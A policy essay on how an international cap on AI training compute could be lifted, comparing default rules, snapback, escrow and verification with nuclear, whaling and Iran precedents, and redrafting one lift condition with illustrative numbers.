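Under Finke's recommendation, the cap on computing power is due to lapse as long as the members have not agreed on conditions for lifting it. Once they agree, it continues by default. China and the NATO countries would make 33 members. If all of them must agree, any one could end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension, so a government that regretted joining would not have to withdraw.

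Once governments have agreed to the cap, it stays by default. A government that wants to keep it can obstruct the finding that would raise it, or insist beforehand on conditions that are unlikely to be met. Finke's fallback of letting a smaller group approve the conditions would leave fewer possible holdouts, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China.

The members could instead reverse the default partway through. If they had not agreed on conditions after five years, the cap would stay for two more years unless two thirds voted to end it. It would then lapse unless two thirds voted to keep it. No single government could decide the outcome either time, and each side would face a date on which inaction produced the outcome it opposed. A minority of more than a third could still wait seven years for the cap to lapse, so this would give the negotiators more time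 without guaranteeing an agreement.

### Which default costs less

Suppose the deadline arrives and the members have decided nothing. Let p be the chance that the danger remains, H the harm from lifting the restriction too early, and B the benefit lost by keeping it after the danger has passed. Lifting has an expected cost of p × H, and keeping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Keeping the restriction is therefore better when

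p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

The table shows the result for four ratios of H to B. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

| Harm of lifting too early, compared with the benefit lost by waiting | Keep the restriction if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |
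| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |

If H is a hundred times B, the restriction should stay whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. This favours safety conditions for lifting it over fixed dates. Negotiators who set a date years ahead would need to be about 99% sure that the danger would be gone by then, whereas with a safety condition, the decision can wait for evidence. But a panel would need the same confidence before lifting the restriction, and experts who disagree about AI may never reach it.

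The result also depends on how long the default lasts. Suppose that each year of waiting loses 1 unit of benefit and that lifting too early does 100 units of harm. A one-year wait is worthwhile if p exceeds about 1%. If the restriction would otherwise stay for 20 years, the lost benefit is 20 units, and p has to exceed 20/120, or about 17%. These thresholds assume that p stays constant and that later benefits count in full. A default that keeps the restriction for a year and then requires a new decision is therefore easier to justify than one that keeps it indefinitely.

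Governments would also use their own losses and gains in the calculation. Suppose they all agree that p is 3% and H is 100. A country that is behind in AI and loses 10 by waiting would keep the restriction only if p exceeded 9%, so it wants the restriction lifted. A country that already has the best systems the rules allow might lose only 0.1, and would keep the restriction at any p above 0.1%. If the restriction protects its lead, it gains by waiting and prefers delay however small the danger is.

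The incumbent can defend its position with the same safety argument that a disinterested government would use, so outsiders will find it hard to tell self-interest from real concern about safety. Non-nuclear states have a similar difficulty when nuclear powers say they can't disarm until international tension eases. An agreement could discourage delay by, for instance, requiring incumbents to pay the other members for every year the restriction continues.

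### Benefits in instalments or in escrow

The calculation treats lifting the cap as a single step, but members can raise it gradually. A small increase puts less at risk than a large one, and the panel can study its effects before approving the next increase.

Instalments also limit what each side can lose if the other breaks its word. If a benefit worth 100 arrives in ten equal parts, a state that performs first risks 10 at a time. Under the North Korean deal, the reactors, which were the largest benefit, came last, and the regular oil instalments were often late.

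In an AI agreement, the instalments for states that accept limits might include computing time or access to existing models for medicine and science. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons inspection agencies already help their members with peaceful uses of those technologies, and suggest that AI agreements could provide for sharing safe applications in the same way.

Escrow would make such promises more reliable. At the start, the donors would hand the benefit to a neutral holder, who would release it as the certifier confirmed each step. Unlike American money for North Korea's oil, the benefit would then not depend on a legislature's vote every year.

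AI chips would be a poor choice for escrow because they would be outdated within a few years. Money or a claim on future computing time would keep its value better. The holder also needs instructions for what to do if a finding is disputed, or the escrow will stall along with the rest of the agreement. The last instalment remains a weak point, because once a state has received it, the others have nothing more to withhold.

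### Snapback

A restriction is safer to lift if members can restore it quickly. Galbraith divides clauses that allow this into three parts: who can activate them, what standard that party must apply, and how long the change takes. In the Iran deal, the 30-day countdown came after the deal's dispute procedure, for a total of about 65 days.

For AI, 65 days is probably too long, because a developer who knew the cap was about to return could rush to finish a training run. Galbraith foresees a similar problem with permission to use force, where states might escalate sharply before the permission ended. An AI agreement could suspend new large training runs immediately and let members debate restoring the full cap afterwards. Snapback still cannot recall copies of a model that a developer has already released.

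A clause for restoring the cap could also be too easy to use. A government might invoke it to hold back a competitor. Galbraith thinks most such clauses should be harder to trigger than the one in the Iran deal. One way is to require two states to act together. Another is to give the decision to a neutral official, who could safely have more discretion and a shorter delay.

The Iranian case shows that restoring a restriction can put inspections at risk. The three European governments had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but they said Iran did not engage seriously. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran moved to suspend its latest agreement with the inspectors after the sanctions returned. An AI agreement should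 therefore put inspections under a separate obligation that continues whether or not the cap is in force, though a state prepared to leave the agreement may ignore that obligation too.

The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal also could be used only against Iran. An AI equivalent could protect the restricted states too, by letting them suspend some of their obligations if an incumbent refused to cooperate with a certification that was due.

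### Verification before it is legally required

The test ban's monitoring network works although the treaty is not in force, partly because technical work began long before the negotiations. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) describes how a Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the treaty later used. Daley proposes much shorter cycles for AI, starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. Chip makers, cloud companies and scientists would test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and which secrets it reveals.

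Early work of this kind would also preserve evidence. In the North Korean case, both sides waited while the traces of past plutonium production decayed. AI developers could start keeping tamper-proof records of large training runs now, so that a future panel could examine them.

The main objection to inspection is the risk of espionage. An inspector who checks how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how a company trains its models or which sites do military work. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. Daley thinks that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more inspection, which increases the fear of spying.

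Better instruments cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. As a partial solution, Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and having a jointly trusted panel test claims about evasion before politicians use them. It is unknown whether these safeguards would hold against a major government's intelligence services.

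### One lift condition redrafted

One of the conditions that Finke quotes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is "strong misuse and proliferation controls". The phrase does not define "strong", specify who judges whether the controls qualify, or set a date. A more exact version might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

1. The cap doubles 90 days after the panel finds that two models, trained at the present cap by different developers, have passed the misuse and theft tests.
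2. In the misuse test, paid experts and members of the public spend six months trying to obtain help with ten set tasks related to weapons of mass destruction. Nobody succeeds on more than one.
3. In the theft test, teams chosen by the panel make 300 separate attempts to copy each model, and every attempt fails.
4. The panel publishes its finding within 12 months of a developer's request. If it misses the deadline, a reserve panel, appointed when the agreement takes effect, decides within six months.
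5. The finding takes effect unless two thirds of the members reject it within the 90 days. A member that has refused access to the testers cannot vote.
6. The panel, or any two members that publish evidence of a serious failure, can restore the earlier cap for new training runs within seven days. If members do this, the cap rises again after 90 days unless the panel confirms their evidence.

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. Seeing all 300 fail would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1%, at least for attackers like those in the test.

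The next table checks the clause against the ways earlier promises stalled.

| Earlier problem | What the clause changes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament: no date and no judge | Adds a deadline and a panel | Governments appoint a weak or partisan panel |
| Whaling: new demands after the scientists had finished, and a three-quarters vote | Fixes the tests in advance; the finding stands unless two thirds reject it | Members argue for years over the ten tasks before signing |
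| North Korea: each side waited for the other | Any developer can start the process | Developers do not trust the testers with their models |
| Test ban: 44 named states | Names no state | Only a few companies can train at the cap, and they decline to take part |
| Iran, 2023: governments had to lift sanctions themselves | Raises the cap automatically | A government keeps a lower cap in its own law |
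| Iran, 2025: states disputed whether snapback was valid | Requires published evidence and the panel's confirmation | States that reject the panel ignore the result |

The companies able to train at the cap have the least to gain from letting others do more, so there is a serious chance they will refuse to participate. The agreement could let only participating companies train at the cap.

Making the condition precise also makes it a less accurate measure of the danger. The clause covers misuse and theft but not the danger that an AI system escapes human control, for which no comparable test exists. Developers would train their models to pass these particular tests. Finke adds that a model in public use faces far more attempts at misuse than any trial can include. Passing the tests would fall far short of showing that the remaining danger was below 1%, so the clause only doubles the cap.

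### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike a zero catch limit for whales, a fixed cap on computing power weakens if members do nothing, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years the cap would allow models that had once taken 32 times as much computing power to train. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer questions, without any new training run.

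A government can therefore loosen the cap by blocking updates to it. Something similar may have happened in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked changes to the Arrangement's control lists. Such delays matter more for AI than they did for the ozone layer, which Finke notes was damaged slowly.

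Governments also disagree more about the danger of advanced AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons. Estimates of p vary enormously, whereas nobody doubted what a nuclear explosion would do. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, although views may converge as the risks become more apparent. Until they do, governments will probably disagree about almost any safety condition and whether it is strict enough.

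The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, but a cap on AI training could also bind the leading American and Chinese companies. Finke cites an estimate that US models are about seven months ahead of China's. If both countries stopped at the same cap, China might catch up, and the United States could become the member most eager to lift it. If better algorithms or data preserved the American lead, China could be the most eager instead.

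Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If a government believes that winning the AI race would give it a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to accept limits. The whaling and nuclear cases don't help with that problem. Because these cases all stalled, they can show how conditional promises fail but not how often they do.
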